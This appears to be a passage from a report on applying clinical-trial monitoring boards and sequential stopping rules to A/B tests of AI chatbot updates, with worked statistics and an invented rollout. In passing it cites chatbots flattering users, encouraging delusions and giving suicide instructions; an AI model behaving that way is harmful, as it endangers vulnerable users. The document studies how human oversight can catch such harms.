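An operator could also count how often its chatbot directs someone to a crisis line or alerts a parent. But a rise in referrals could mean that an update is harming more people or that it has made the chatbot better at noticing people already in danger. The board couldn't tell which without knowing how many people needed a referral, which is what it hoped to learn from the count.

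A dispute over ChatGPT's teen mode shows that the count can be misleading. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that the parents' accounts received no alerts.

OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the institute, replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. It said notifications came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. Whatever the cause, anyone counting alerts from the new accounts would have concluded those teenagers were fine.

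Hospital and death records are the closest match to the outcomes in a heart trial, and they would also capture harms that happen away from the chatbot. A company would normally need permission to link these records to its users. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the records can arrive months late.

Medical records miss distress that never reaches a doctor. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She later died. Her medical records could not have contained the warning in her chats, and the chats alone could not have established what happened to her. A board would need both kinds of evidence about the same person, so it could hardly avoid deciding who may read the conversations.

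### What randomized studies have found

The OpenAI and MIT study is a useful precedent for a board because it measured both conversations and people. Participants agreed to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked, which made nine groups.

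The differences between groups were tiny, and sometimes a group did better on one measure but worse on another. People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. A company that wanted to launch a more personal chatbot could emphasize the dependence score, and a critic could emphasize loneliness, unless the protocol had already made one of them the primary outcome.

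The study also found that supportive language is a poor guide to how users fare. The text chatbot scored as the most supportive on automated labels. It showed empathy in 47% of its messages, against 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one, and it reminded people most often of the value of human relationships. A board that relied only on these labels would have favored text, even though people in the text groups finished lonelier and more dependent than those in the voice groups for the same amount of daily use.

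Over the four weeks, loneliness fell slightly across the groups, but so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone in the study used it. The season or the holidays might have been responsible.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI well-being tool for students at several institutions, had the control group that the earlier study lacked. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, probably as students made friends, but it fell faster among those with the tool. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the tool with the entire improvement. The tool also seemed to make students more resilient and to increase positive feelings more than it reduced negative ones. But the tool was built to support well-being, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a general chatbot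 that people use for many purposes, from homework to emotional support.

In the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot, Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to use Therabot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. Clinicians supervised all of the chatbot's responses and corrected it 13 times, for instance after it gave inappropriate medical advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot with a level of supervision that would be too expensive for any mass-market product.

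It isn't clear whether any of these three trials had a monitoring board. Fang and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, which is a different safeguard. Therabot's clinicians watched individual conversations more closely than a board would, but their job was to correct the chatbot. A clinician reading one conversation can't tell whether people in one arm of the trial are doing worse than those in the other.

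### Adverse events that nobody defined

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health, including Therabot. Only two studies reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none of the 21 defined the term. The review mentions clinicians, counselors and moderators as supervisors of these chatbots, but no monitoring board.

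The reality is probably worse, because the reviewers included only studies that reported something about safety. The chatbots were also for people with depression, trauma, eating disorders and dementia, where one might expect the most care. Some failures were serious. HopeBot, a depression-screening chatbot, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

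The two studies with formal monitoring were Therabot's and a trial of the chatbot Woebot. Woebot's researchers recorded four instances of undesired behavior, including a message that endorsed being hungover, and no serious harm. The review's examples from both studies are mostly things the chatbot said. In a drug trial, by contrast, an adverse event is something that happens to the patient, and defective pills are reported separately.

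A board needs separate lists of bad replies and of harm to users. A chatbot can give terrible advice that the user ignores, or reply pleasantly every time to someone who is becoming increasingly isolated. If researchers log only bad replies, they will record the harmless mistake and miss the isolation.

The reviewers note that FDA's advisers on digital health have called for definitions of adverse events specific to AI. Until someone writes them, a board could start with medicine's definition of a serious event and ask users about those events in the same way and equally often in both arms. If staff followed up only with users who complained, they would find more harm in whichever version annoyed people more.

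### Slow harms and vulnerable users

Most of AI companies' monitoring is designed to catch individual dangerous messages. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that companies concentrate on acute crises partly because those are visible and can lead to lawsuits. A chatbot can also do harm over months through replies that are individually harmless. Suppose an anxious user asks every evening whether it's all right to skip a party, and the chatbot kindly says yes. After three months, the user may have stopped going out.

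A reviewer who sees one conversation at a time can't detect this. Williams and colleagues want oversight that follows the same person across many sessions, as a supervisor follows a therapist's work with a patient. In an A/B test, a board could track monthly changes in each person's questionnaire scores and conversations, and compare them between arms.

Without random assignment, such changes are hard to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users twice, found that continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. But some people may have turned to the chatbot because their friendships were already fading. The researchers also changed a key question between surveys. The first survey asked users to pick their main reason for using the chatbots, but many had several, so the second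 asked them to rate each one. That change was sensible for research, but a board would want the questions settled before the test began.

Other studies have found the opposite. *CoMPASS* (2026), which introduces a test of how chatbots respond to users who are growing attached to them, cites research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Both findings could be correct. A chatbot can comfort someone in one conversation and still replace a friendship over a year, and a two-week test would detect only the comfort.

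An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT study scored an average of 1.45 for emotional dependence after their first week, on a scale that starts at 1, so most had almost none. Those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent by the end, and those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were more likely to end up lonely. The researchers treat these findings as tentative because the experiment did not control these factors, so they may not have caused the differences.

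A board should therefore look at vulnerable groups separately, and choose them before the test begins. Obvious candidates are teenagers, people who have used companion apps, and heavy users. The board should define heavy users by how much they used the chatbot before the test, since the update might turn light users into heavy ones. Therabot's researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. This was prudent for a trial of an experimental therapy, but such people already use consumer chatbots, and leaving them out of the results wouldn't protect them.

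Even a large test may produce only a few cases of a very rare event. Kellogg and colleagues suggest combining evidence across tasks that depend on the same ability. In their example, a hospital uses one AI model to write three kinds of summary, and each occasionally leaves something out. Staff have to combine the reports to see that the omissions occur with very long records. A chatbot's board could similarly combine cases in which the model encouraged a delusion, whether the conversation began with physics, religion or a marriage. The board should not add milder events just to raise the count, because a thousand bad moods could obscure five psychotic episodes.

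### When more use is a bad sign

A board can't treat a rise in use as a good sign, because users came back more often to HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o. People also spend more time with a chatbot as they become dependent on it.

In medical terms, the amount of use is closer to a dose than an outcome. A board should see it, especially for the heaviest users. If their use rises, the board has reason to look harder at their survey scores and adverse events, but it shouldn't count the rise as a benefit to weigh against those harms.

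The board should compare everyone assigned to the new version with everyone assigned to the old one, however much they used it. In the OpenAI and MIT study, people assigned to text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and those assigned to the expressive voice averaged 6.16. Fang and colleagues found better results for the voice after adjusting for time spent, in effect comparing people who had used the two versions equally. This is reasonable for estimating what a minute of each version does to someone, but if an update harms people by keeping them online longer, the adjustment would remove that harm from the results.

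## Rules for when to stop

Once a monitoring board has chosen its outcomes, it has to decide how large a difference between the arms should make it act. That threshold depends partly on how often the board checks the data, because each additional check increases the risk of acting on a difference that is due to chance.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Statisticians often express the difference between two arms as a z-value, which is the observed difference divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. If two versions of a chatbot are equally safe, z will fall beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time, so testing once at the 5% level carries a 1-in-20 risk of a false alarm.

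The risk of a false alarm rises to 14.2% for someone who tests five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as z passes 1.96. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture slides on clinical trials, gives 19.3% for ten looks and 24.8% for twenty. Anyone who keeps checking forever will eventually get a false alarm. Five looks at one trial carry less risk than five unrelated tests, which would carry about 23%, because each look includes all the earlier data.

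Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of an ineffective treatment, with patients in both arms having a 30% chance of success. With 143 patients in each arm, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference. At the end of the trial, with about two and a half times as many patients, the same gap of 16 would not have been significant.

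Staged rollouts make the problem somewhat worse. If a company checks the results from 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone, most of the data at each look is new, so the looks behave more like separate tests. With three looks, the risk of a false alarm is 10.7% if they are equally spaced and can approach 14.3% if they are not.

### Two classic boundaries

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. The table shows two well-known ways to do this for five equally spaced looks. Both keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

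| Look | Risk of a false alarm so far with a threshold of 1.96 | Pocock boundary | O'Brien-Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 2.413 | 2.040 |

Stuart Pocock's 1977 boundary is the same at every look, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 boundary starts very high and falls. Their boundary at any look is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number. This is equivalent to a fixed threshold for the running total of evidence, which only an enormous difference could reach early in a trial.

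The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is usually better for judging benefit. Its last value is close to 1.96, so the early looks add very little to the number of patients the trial needs. In a four-look example from the University of Washington slides, a trial that would need 165 patients per arm without interim looks needs 168 with O'Brien-Fleming-style boundaries and 195 with Pocock-style ones. Early data can also be the least reliable, because staff may still be learning the trial's procedures. According to the slides, Pocock recommends against his own method.

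### When the looks don't fall on schedule

Both boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but patients enroll slowly and board members have other jobs. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the risk of a false alarm as a budget. The board decides in advance how fast to spend the budget, then calculates each boundary from the amount available when it meets. Their most popular spending function, for a 2.5% risk in one direction, is:

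α*(t) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)]

Here t is the share of the trial's planned information that the board has so far. For deaths or heart attacks, this is the number of events to date divided by the number expected by the end. Φ(x) is the probability that a z-value due to chance falls below x, and α*(t) is the total false-positive risk the board may have used by then. At the end of the trial t is 1, and the formula gives the full 2.5%. A board watching for differences in both directions has a second 2.5% for the other direction.

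If a trial expects 200 deaths and the board first meets after 58, t is 0.29. The formula then allows a risk of about 3 in 100,000, which puts the boundary at 4.00. If the board next meets after 110 deaths, the total allowed risk rises to 0.25% and the boundary falls to 2.81. At the end, the boundary is 1.97. These boundaries resemble O'Brien and Fleming's. A different function, 0.025 × ln[1 + (e − 1)t], gives boundaries like Pocock's by using about 30% of the total allowed risk at the first of five looks.

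The board still has to guess how many events the trial will produce. In CAST, the trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, the planners expected 425 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests but later lowered the estimate to about 300. The 48 events by April 1989 were therefore 16% of the expected total rather than 11%. CAST used a simpler spending function, which put the boundary at 2.97, and the z-value was 3.22 in the direction of harm.

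The board may change when it reviews the data, but not in response to the results. If it calls an emergency meeting because one arm seems to be doing badly, the calculation no longer strictly holds. This limitation is awkward for a safety board, which can hardly promise never to call such a meeting.

### Why harm needs less proof

If a board wrongly concludes that a drug works, doctors may prescribe it for years, and patients may refuse to join another trial in which they could get a placebo. If it wrongly concludes that the drug is harmful, it can keep a good drug from people who need it, but the patients in the trial are no worse off than before they joined, because they go back to the treatment they would have had anyway. A board also doesn't need to know exactly how dangerous a drug is before advising patients to stop taking it.

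CAST's board applied this reasoning after the trial's first two drugs turned out to be deadly. When the trial continued with the third drug, the board allowed a 5% risk of wrongly finding harm but only a 2.5% risk of wrongly finding benefit.

There is an exception when the drug seems to be improving the trial's main outcome. In its 2024 draft, FDA notes that the board may then need to establish a harm more definitively so that it can weigh the harm against the benefit. The same conflict could easily arise with a chatbot. For example, an update might make the model better at challenging delusions but leave some users feeling rejected. If the board advised a rollback at the first sign of distress, it might return other users to a version that encouraged their delusions.

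The ordinary rule makes sense for most updates, because the old version still works and users lose little by waiting a month for a better one.

### Boundaries as advice

Ciolino and colleagues recommend that boards treat stopping boundaries as guidelines and never read them in isolation. The EARLY trial of atabecestat, a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, had a formal rule for stopping for futility. But it ended because some patients developed serious liver problems, and the drug's possible benefits were judged not to justify the risk. By then, 557 of a planned 1,650 people had joined. Later analysis showed that the drug had also worsened patients' thinking within three months.

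A board may also use its judgment to continue a test. In September 1988, CAST's board decided to continue the trial regardless of which arm was the placebo, although the z-value was 3.43 toward harm, beyond the 3.22 boundary that its spending rule would have set. A board overseeing a chatbot test might have reason to continue if it found that the software labeling conversations had changed halfway through, or that an error had put more teenagers in one arm than the other.

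A board that can always find a reason to continue might as well have no stopping boundary. A charter could let members override the boundary only if they record their reasons before seeing any more results. This wouldn't prevent bad decisions, but it would make them easier to recognize afterward.

### Checking at any time

Five scheduled looks would seem strange to engineers who can watch an A/B test minute by minute. Ordinary tests aren't valid when checked continuously, but telling people not to peek hasn't worked very well. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) argue that users are right to want to act on data as it arrives, and that statisticians should give them tests that allow it.

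These tests can be understood as bets. Suppose a board starts with one dollar and bets on paper against the claim that two versions of a chatbot are equally safe. If the arms are the same size and the claim is true, each new crisis is equally likely to come from either arm. The board multiplies its money by 4/3 whenever a crisis occurs in the new version's arm and by 2/3 whenever one occurs in the old version's. These odds are fair, so if the versions are equally safe, the board can't expect to make money however long it plays, and its chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

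The board's running total is called an e-value. The board can check it after every crisis and stop when it reaches 20, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the imaginary diabetes trial, with 30 heart attacks on the drug and 12 on placebo, the total would have grown to about $43.

The multipliers 4/3 and 2/3 work best if the new version doubles the risk. Johari and colleagues avoid guessing the size of the effect by averaging over many possible sizes. They report the result as an always-valid p-value, which in the betting example is 1 divided by the highest total so far. A related tool, the confidence sequence, gives a range for the true difference that narrows as data arrive. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true difference throughout the entire test.

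Johari and colleagues compared their method, which allows this freedom, with conventional tests, using data from more than 40,000 experiments on a commercial testing platform. (Two of the three researchers had worked for Optimizely, a company in this business, and the third advised it.) Their method sometimes needed two or three times as many users as a conventional test planned with perfect knowledge of the effect, which nobody has. When the planners' guess at the effect was wrong by 30% or 50%, the new method was typically much faster.

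Other companies have adopted similar tools. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that Adobe released to customers after trying the method on thousands of real experiments. At Microsoft, Deng, Lu and Chen proved in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) that Bayesian tests, which start from an assumption about how likely various effects are, can also be monitored continuously if the stopping rule is suitable.

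Netflix, for example, runs a small A/B test of new software before a general release. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that one such test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. Another took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some videos from playing. Netflix's previous method would have taken half an hour or longer.

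Lindon and colleagues also compared the whole range of delays in each group, because the average can stay the same while people with the worst connections wait longer. A board could check in the same way whether a chatbot update leaves the average loneliness score unchanged but makes the loneliest users lonelier.

A board could not expect to detect problems as quickly as Netflix does, though. A video's failure to start is apparent within seconds, but a user may take months to become isolated, and no statistical method can detect a harm before it happens. Continuous tests would help a board most with harms that appear quickly, or when it needs to call an emergency meeting.

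### Guardrails

Many companies also use guardrail metrics, which must not get much worse even though the change isn't meant to improve them. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out the rules that Spotify's testing platform uses. The rules divide measurements into success metrics, guardrail metrics, deterioration metrics and checks on the quality of the experiment, such as whether the two groups are the right size.

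Guardrails and deterioration metrics differ in the burden of proof. A change fails on a deterioration metric if the company finds evidence that it made things worse, but it passes on a guardrail only if the company has evidence that any worsening is smaller than an agreed margin. If a test is too small to show either, the change passes on the deterioration metric and fails on the guardrail.

Spotify proposes the weaker check for some metrics because choosing a margin would complicate things for staff without statistical training. This is reasonable for a music app. For suicide attempts or psychiatric hospital stays, the charter should use the stricter check wherever there are enough events. With the weaker check, the company could make an update look safe by testing it on very few people.

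### An invented rollout

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to launch a warmer personality for its chatbot. With the current version, 1.0 in every 1,000 users has a mental health crisis within 30 days, as confirmed by clinicians who don't know which version the person used. The board wants a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1 per 1,000, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

For rare events, the number of users needed in each arm is roughly (1.96 + 1.28)² times the sum of the two event rates, divided by the square of their difference. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 1.28 to a 90% chance of detection. For rates of 0.0010 and 0.0011, this gives 10.5 × 0.0021 ÷ 0.0001², or about 2.2 million users per arm.

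Each month, the company randomly assigns 880,000 more users, half to each version. After each monthly group completes its 30 days, the board meets and sees the totals so far.

| Look | Users per arm | Crises, old version | Crises, new version | z-value | O'Brien-Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440,000 | 431 | 492 | 2.01 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 880,000 | 874 | 955 | 1.89 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 1,320,000 | 1,322 | 1,452 | 2.47 | 2.634 |
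| 4 | 1,760,000 | 1,757 | 1,930 | 2.85 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 2,200,000 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 2.040 |

At the first look, the z-value was 2.01, so someone using the ordinary threshold of 1.96 would have declared the new version harmful. They would have been right, because the update in this invented example does cause harm, but 2.01 isn't strong evidence when four more looks are planned. A month later, the z-value had fallen below 1.96. At the fourth look, it crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, and the board recommended a pause.

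By then, users of the new version had had 173 more crises than users of the old one, or about 98 more per million users. After adjusting for repeated looks at the data, the plausible range is roughly 20 to 177 more per million. If the company had released the update to 300 million people, there would have been between 6,000 and 53,000 additional crises in the first month. The estimate of 98 per million is probably a little high, as estimates are in trials that stop early for benefit.

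A Pocock boundary of 2.413 would have stopped the rollout a month earlier, at the third look. Stopping for early harm is particularly slow with the O'Brien-Fleming boundary. If the old version's arm had 440 crises at the first look, the new version's arm would need about 586, one-third more, to cross the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, compared with about 515 for the Pocock boundary.

The usual preference for O'Brien-Fleming boundaries therefore doesn't carry over well to harm. It makes sense when stopping early by mistake would put an ineffective drug on the market, but here the same mistake would delay a new personality. A board could use an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for claims of benefit and a flatter one for harm.

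### How large a difference matters

A doubling is much easier to detect than a 10% rise. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 1 to 2 crises per 1,000 users takes about 31,500 users per arm, which a chatbot's operator could recruit in an afternoon.

Very large tests can make trivial differences statistically significant. Suppose users' loneliness scores typically vary by half a point from person to person on a four-point scale. With 10 million users in each arm, a difference of 0.0005 points would count as significant, though no user could notice it. If a board recommended a pause for every significant difference, the company would soon start ignoring its recommendations.

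The charter therefore needs to set a harmful effect size for each important outcome, meaning the smallest difference that would justify action. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar approach for medical AI, testing whether a system's performance has dropped by more than a preset threshold instead of whether it has changed at all. The proposal covers only systems that make predictions, such as diagnoses, and excludes language models. Even in this better-studied field, only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review the paper cites.

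For severe harms, the charter should state this threshold as a number of people, because percentages can make a serious problem look small. With 300 million users, a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 crises per 1,000 means 30,000 more people in crisis. For mild outcomes, the size of the change for each person matters more, because millions of imperceptible changes in mood don't add up to one serious injury.

If the charter in the invented rollout had set the limit at 50 additional crises per million users, the board could not have been certain that the update exceeded it, since the plausible range started at 20. But the best estimate was nearly double the limit, and that is enough to justify a pause when the harm is this serious.

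### Events too rare to compare

Suppose an update doubles the risk of a rare event, from 1 to 2 per million users. The formula gives about 31.5 million users per arm, or 63 million in total. The board would expect about 32 cases in one arm and 63 in the other. These are the same numbers as when the risk doubles from 1 per 1,000, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of events rather than the number of users.

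Few companies would run a test that large, and by the time it finished, the new version would have caused about 30 of the events it was meant to prevent. For harms this rare, the board has to look at individual cases.

The FDA notes that for some events, a single case can be enough to judge whether a drug was responsible. Its examples are agranulocytosis, a sudden loss of white blood cells, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Few people develop either unless a drug causes it. Heart attacks often happen without a drug causing them, so the board has to compare how often they occur in each arm of the trial.

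A transcript may show more about a chatbot's role in a harm than a medical chart shows about a drug's role. The board can act on a single case if a chatbot explains how to carry out a suicide and the user follows its instructions, but a single case of a user becoming psychotic after ordinary conversations about work shows very little. The charter should list the events that require immediate review and specify who conducts it. The board doesn't need to read every report, and the FDA advises against routinely reviewing all adverse events one by one.

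Before recommending a rollback, the board should check whether the old version gives the same instructions. If it does, rolling back would protect nobody.

### Many outcomes at once

A board will want to track more than one harm. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes once each at the 5% level and the update affects none of them, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating the tests as data accumulate increases that chance.

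The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of a false alarm among the outcomes, so with five outcomes, each gets 1% instead of 5%. For five looks, this raises the Pocock boundary from 2.413 to 2.986. The board in the invented rollout would then have missed the harm at the third look and at the fourth, when z was 2.85. A boundary this strict defeats the purpose of requiring less proof for harm.

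A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Johari and colleagues showed that both corrections can work with always-valid p-values, and Dolin and colleagues point to versions for e-values. This approach suits a long list of milder outcomes where an alarm only prompts a closer look. A board could test two or three severe harms separately, each with its own limit on false alarms, and use the false discovery rate for everything else. It could then check any surprising result in the next group of users before treating it as real.

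*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* shows that if a company requires an update to pass every guardrail, it needs to correct its false-positive rate only for the number of success metrics. Adding a guardrail doesn't make a bad update more likely to pass, but it does increase the chance that a good one fails through bad luck. A company therefore has a legitimate reason to object to a very long list of guardrails.

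Errors also accumulate from one update to the next. *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* (Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues, 2024) applied clinical-trial boundaries to simulated company tests in which five new versions were tested in turn against the current one. When none of the five was better, one still ended up the winner in about 12% of simulations, because each test had a 2.5% chance of wrongly favoring the new version.

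The more updates a standing board reviewed, the more likely it would be to raise a false alarm about harm. If it reviewed 20 harmless updates in a year, each with a 2.5% risk of a false alarm, it would have about a 40% chance of recommending at least one unnecessary pause. That risk would be tolerable if the company could resume the rollout after a few weeks of further checks.

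## Access to unblinded data

The board in the invented rollout received accurate totals for both arms every month. A real board would get its totals from the company, which could make mistakes or leave things out. Drug trials reduce this risk by controlling who handles the results before the board sees them.

### How results reach a medical board

Hospital staff enter each patient's results in a trial database. In a blinded trial, the database doesn't show who received the drug, and a separate list holds that information. Before a board meeting, the reporting statistician combines the two, compares the treatment groups and writes the closed part of the report. A firewall of written rules and restricted computer permissions keeps the combined data from everyone else working on the trial.

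RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in the hospital with COVID-19, prepared unblinded analyses for its monitoring board unusually quickly. Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues (2022), who were the board and its statisticians, describe the process in *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial*. The trial sometimes recruited more than 500 patients a day, and at first the board met every two weeks. About 48 hours before each meeting, staff collated the data without knowing who had received which treatment. Two statisticians then separately programmed and ran the comparison and checked their results against each other. The board received only a handful of pages on each treatment. As the trial went on, its data team also used more than 25 health service datasets and registries, which captured outcomes that hospital staff missed, for instance when a patient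 moved to another hospital.

As in most product tests, the people running the RECOVERY trial could see what each person was getting, because the doctors and patients knew the treatments. But they didn't see the totals for each treatment group. The two statisticians who prepared those totals worked at the University of Oxford, which sponsored the trial. FDA generally discourages sponsors from using their own employees for this work, but accepts it if a credible firewall separates them from the people running the trial. An AI company might need the same exception at first, because few outsiders know its data systems.

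### Who may see the comparison

In its 2006 guidance, FDA advises that generally only the board and the statisticians who prepare its reports should have access to unblinded interim data. Under FDA's 2024 draft guidance, results are unblinded whenever someone reviews them by study arm, even if the arms are labeled only A and B, so a sponsor can't get around the restriction by hiding the arms' names.

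Under ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, which FDA issued as guidance in 1998, an interim analysis should be "a completely confidential process." The doctors running the trial should learn only whether it will continue, stop or change. Under the newer ICH guideline that EMA applies, the sponsor should also document who saw unblinded data, when and why, and shouldn't have exclusive control of the data that hospitals enter, because it could then change them without anyone noticing.

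Britain's medicines agency asked the RECOVERY trial's board several times to suspend recruitment or hand over unblinded figures on deaths. The board sometimes shared figures on other specific safety outcomes, but it refused to release the main results. It feared that officials who saw immature results might close part of the trial too early and would be less objective when they judged the final ones. This account is Sandercock and colleagues' own side of the dispute. Their argument is also weaker for a chatbot, since no regulator is waiting to judge the final result.

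Statisticians still disagree about how separate the reporting statistician should be. Ellenberg notes that an outsider may know the trial less well than the statistician who helped design it, and so may explain the results less clearly. Some trials let the original statistician report to the board, and bring in another who hasn't seen the results if the sponsor wants to change the design. Thomas Fleming and colleagues (2017) accept an independent group but want it to know the trial in depth. NCTU, a clinical trials unit in Nottingham, points out in its guidance on blinding statisticians that current practice doesn't rest on empirical evidence, and that always keeping the trial's own statistician blinded can be costly.

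### Whether the board should start with coded arms

The FDA recommends giving the board the real treatment assignments, partly because without them it can't apply a lower standard of proof for harm than for benefit. Some people would instead have the board see the arms only under coded labels, as CAST's board did at first.

Side effects can also reveal which coded group received the drug. If doctors know that a drug causes rashes, a table with 80 rashes in Group A and five in Group B shows that Group A received it. To prevent this, the statistician would have to switch the labels between tables, so that Group A in the table of rashes was Group B in the table of deaths. Board members could then no longer weigh the drug's benefits against its harms, which FDA considers their most critical job.

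*Masked Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, a 1998 essay in the New England Journal of Medicine, questioned the practice in its subtitle, "Blind Stupidity?" Many trials now compromise by sending the board a coded report and, separately, the key that identifies the treatment groups. *Tropomyosin Receptor Antagonism in Cylindromatosis (TRAC)*, the protocol for a trial of a skin tumor ointment, instead lets the board choose to unblind coded results in the closed session. Supplying the key every time is safer, because members who have to ask for it may put off asking.

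Codes would achieve little for a chatbot anyway, since members could often recognize a flattering version from its replies.

### The company is already watching

An AI company runs its own A/B tests, so its software assigns the users, records what they do and can show staff the results by arm as they arrive. Staff need some of those results quickly, because the new version might crash or give dangerous answers. Blinding the company would require an outsider to control both the assignments and the logs, and engineers to fix faults without knowing which version had them. Few companies would agree to this, and it might make their products less safe.

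Keeping results from staff is less useful in a test of deployed AI than in a drug trial. A doctor who knows that a drug is doing well may recruit different patients, but software keeps assigning users at random whatever the staff know. The larger danger is that staff who dislike the results will end the test early, pick a new main outcome or quietly adjust one of the versions. A board can't stop staff from looking at the results, so it should make sure it has access to all the data they see.

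Medicine has some precedents for handling access to unblinded data. When a sponsor monitors its own trial results by treatment arm, the 1998 FDA guidance calls for particular care, including written procedures and minutes that record the interim results. If a sponsor uses interim results to justify changing its trial, FDA will typically ask to see them too. Major‐Pedersen and colleagues report that in the thyroid cancer study of GLP-1 drugs, a contractor gave each company the data on its own drug so that the company could keep monitoring the drug's safety.

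A charter could therefore entitle the board to see any result by arm on the same day the company's decision-makers see it. The reporting statistician would still prepare a separate analysis, since the company's dashboard might omit outcomes the company didn't think to measure.

The board's members would still need to sign confidentiality agreements. The company should also promise not to publicize favorable interim figures; Orexigen publicized such figures during the LIGHT trial.

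### Who can still work blinded

The people who label conversations don't need to know which version a user had. The FDA considers blinded outcome reviewers particularly valuable when the outcome is subjective and the treatment isn't blinded, as in a chatbot test that measures distress.

*Intensive Interaction for children and young people*, the protocol for a trial in children with profound learning disabilities, describes how to keep the researchers who code outcomes blinded when everyone else, including parents and school staff, knows which children are getting the new approach. These researchers can't open the folders that hold unblinded data, and the trial team reminds schools not to tell them the assignments. If one of them finds out anyway, the team records it and, where possible, gives that school's data to someone else.

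A company could also check whether its blinding works. The skin tumor trial asks patients which side of the body they think got the real drug, and why. The company could ask its conversation labelers, human or AI, to guess the arm in the same way. If they were right about half the time, they would probably be blinded in practice, but at 80% the company would have to show them less of each conversation.

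The company could stay blinded to outcomes that develop slowly, such as loneliness. An outside research firm could send users the questionnaires and pass the answers directly to the reporting statistician. The company doesn't need these answers right away to keep the product running, and without them its product teams couldn't tune the chatbot to improve the loneliness score during the test.

### A minimum data package

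The charter should list what the company must provide. Most of it would go to the reporting statistician, who would condense it into a report about as short as RECOVERY's.

| Item | What it allows the board to check |
|---|---|
| Version history: dated changes to the model, its training, the system prompt and features | Whether the versions stayed the same during the test |
| Assignment log: which coded user was in which arm, and from when | Whether assignment was random and anyone is missing |
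| Results by arm and subgroup, including outcomes outside the plan | Whether a good average hides harm to teenagers or heavy users |
| List of all tests of the change, including abandoned ones | Whether the company is showing only the favorable tests |
| Incident reports from users, families and staff, with the user's arm | Whether there are harms that no metric covers |
| Internal objections, in the objectors' own words | Whether staff noticed something the metrics missed |
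| Right to order new analyses | Whether a worrying pattern survives a closer look |

The assignment log matters because it can show whether users are missing from the results. Suppose a company says it split users equally at random, but its results cover 500,000 people on the old version and 497,000 on the new one. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 300 tests. The missing 3,000 may have deleted their accounts. If 100 of them had a mental health crisis first, leaving them out could reduce the new version's total from 600 crises to 500, the same as the old version's.

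Leaving out abandoned tests can mislead a board even when every number it sees is correct. Suppose a company builds ten equally harmful versions of an update and tests each on different users. The harm is large enough to give an average z-value of 2, but by luck the best-looking of the ten would have a z-value of about 0.5 on average. A board that saw only that test would find almost no sign of harm.

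In the GPT-4o case, the Model Behavior team's objections would have been the most useful information for a monitoring board to see. Staff may write less candidly if they know outsiders will read their messages. The charter could require the company to share only formal objections and let any employee send one to the board directly.

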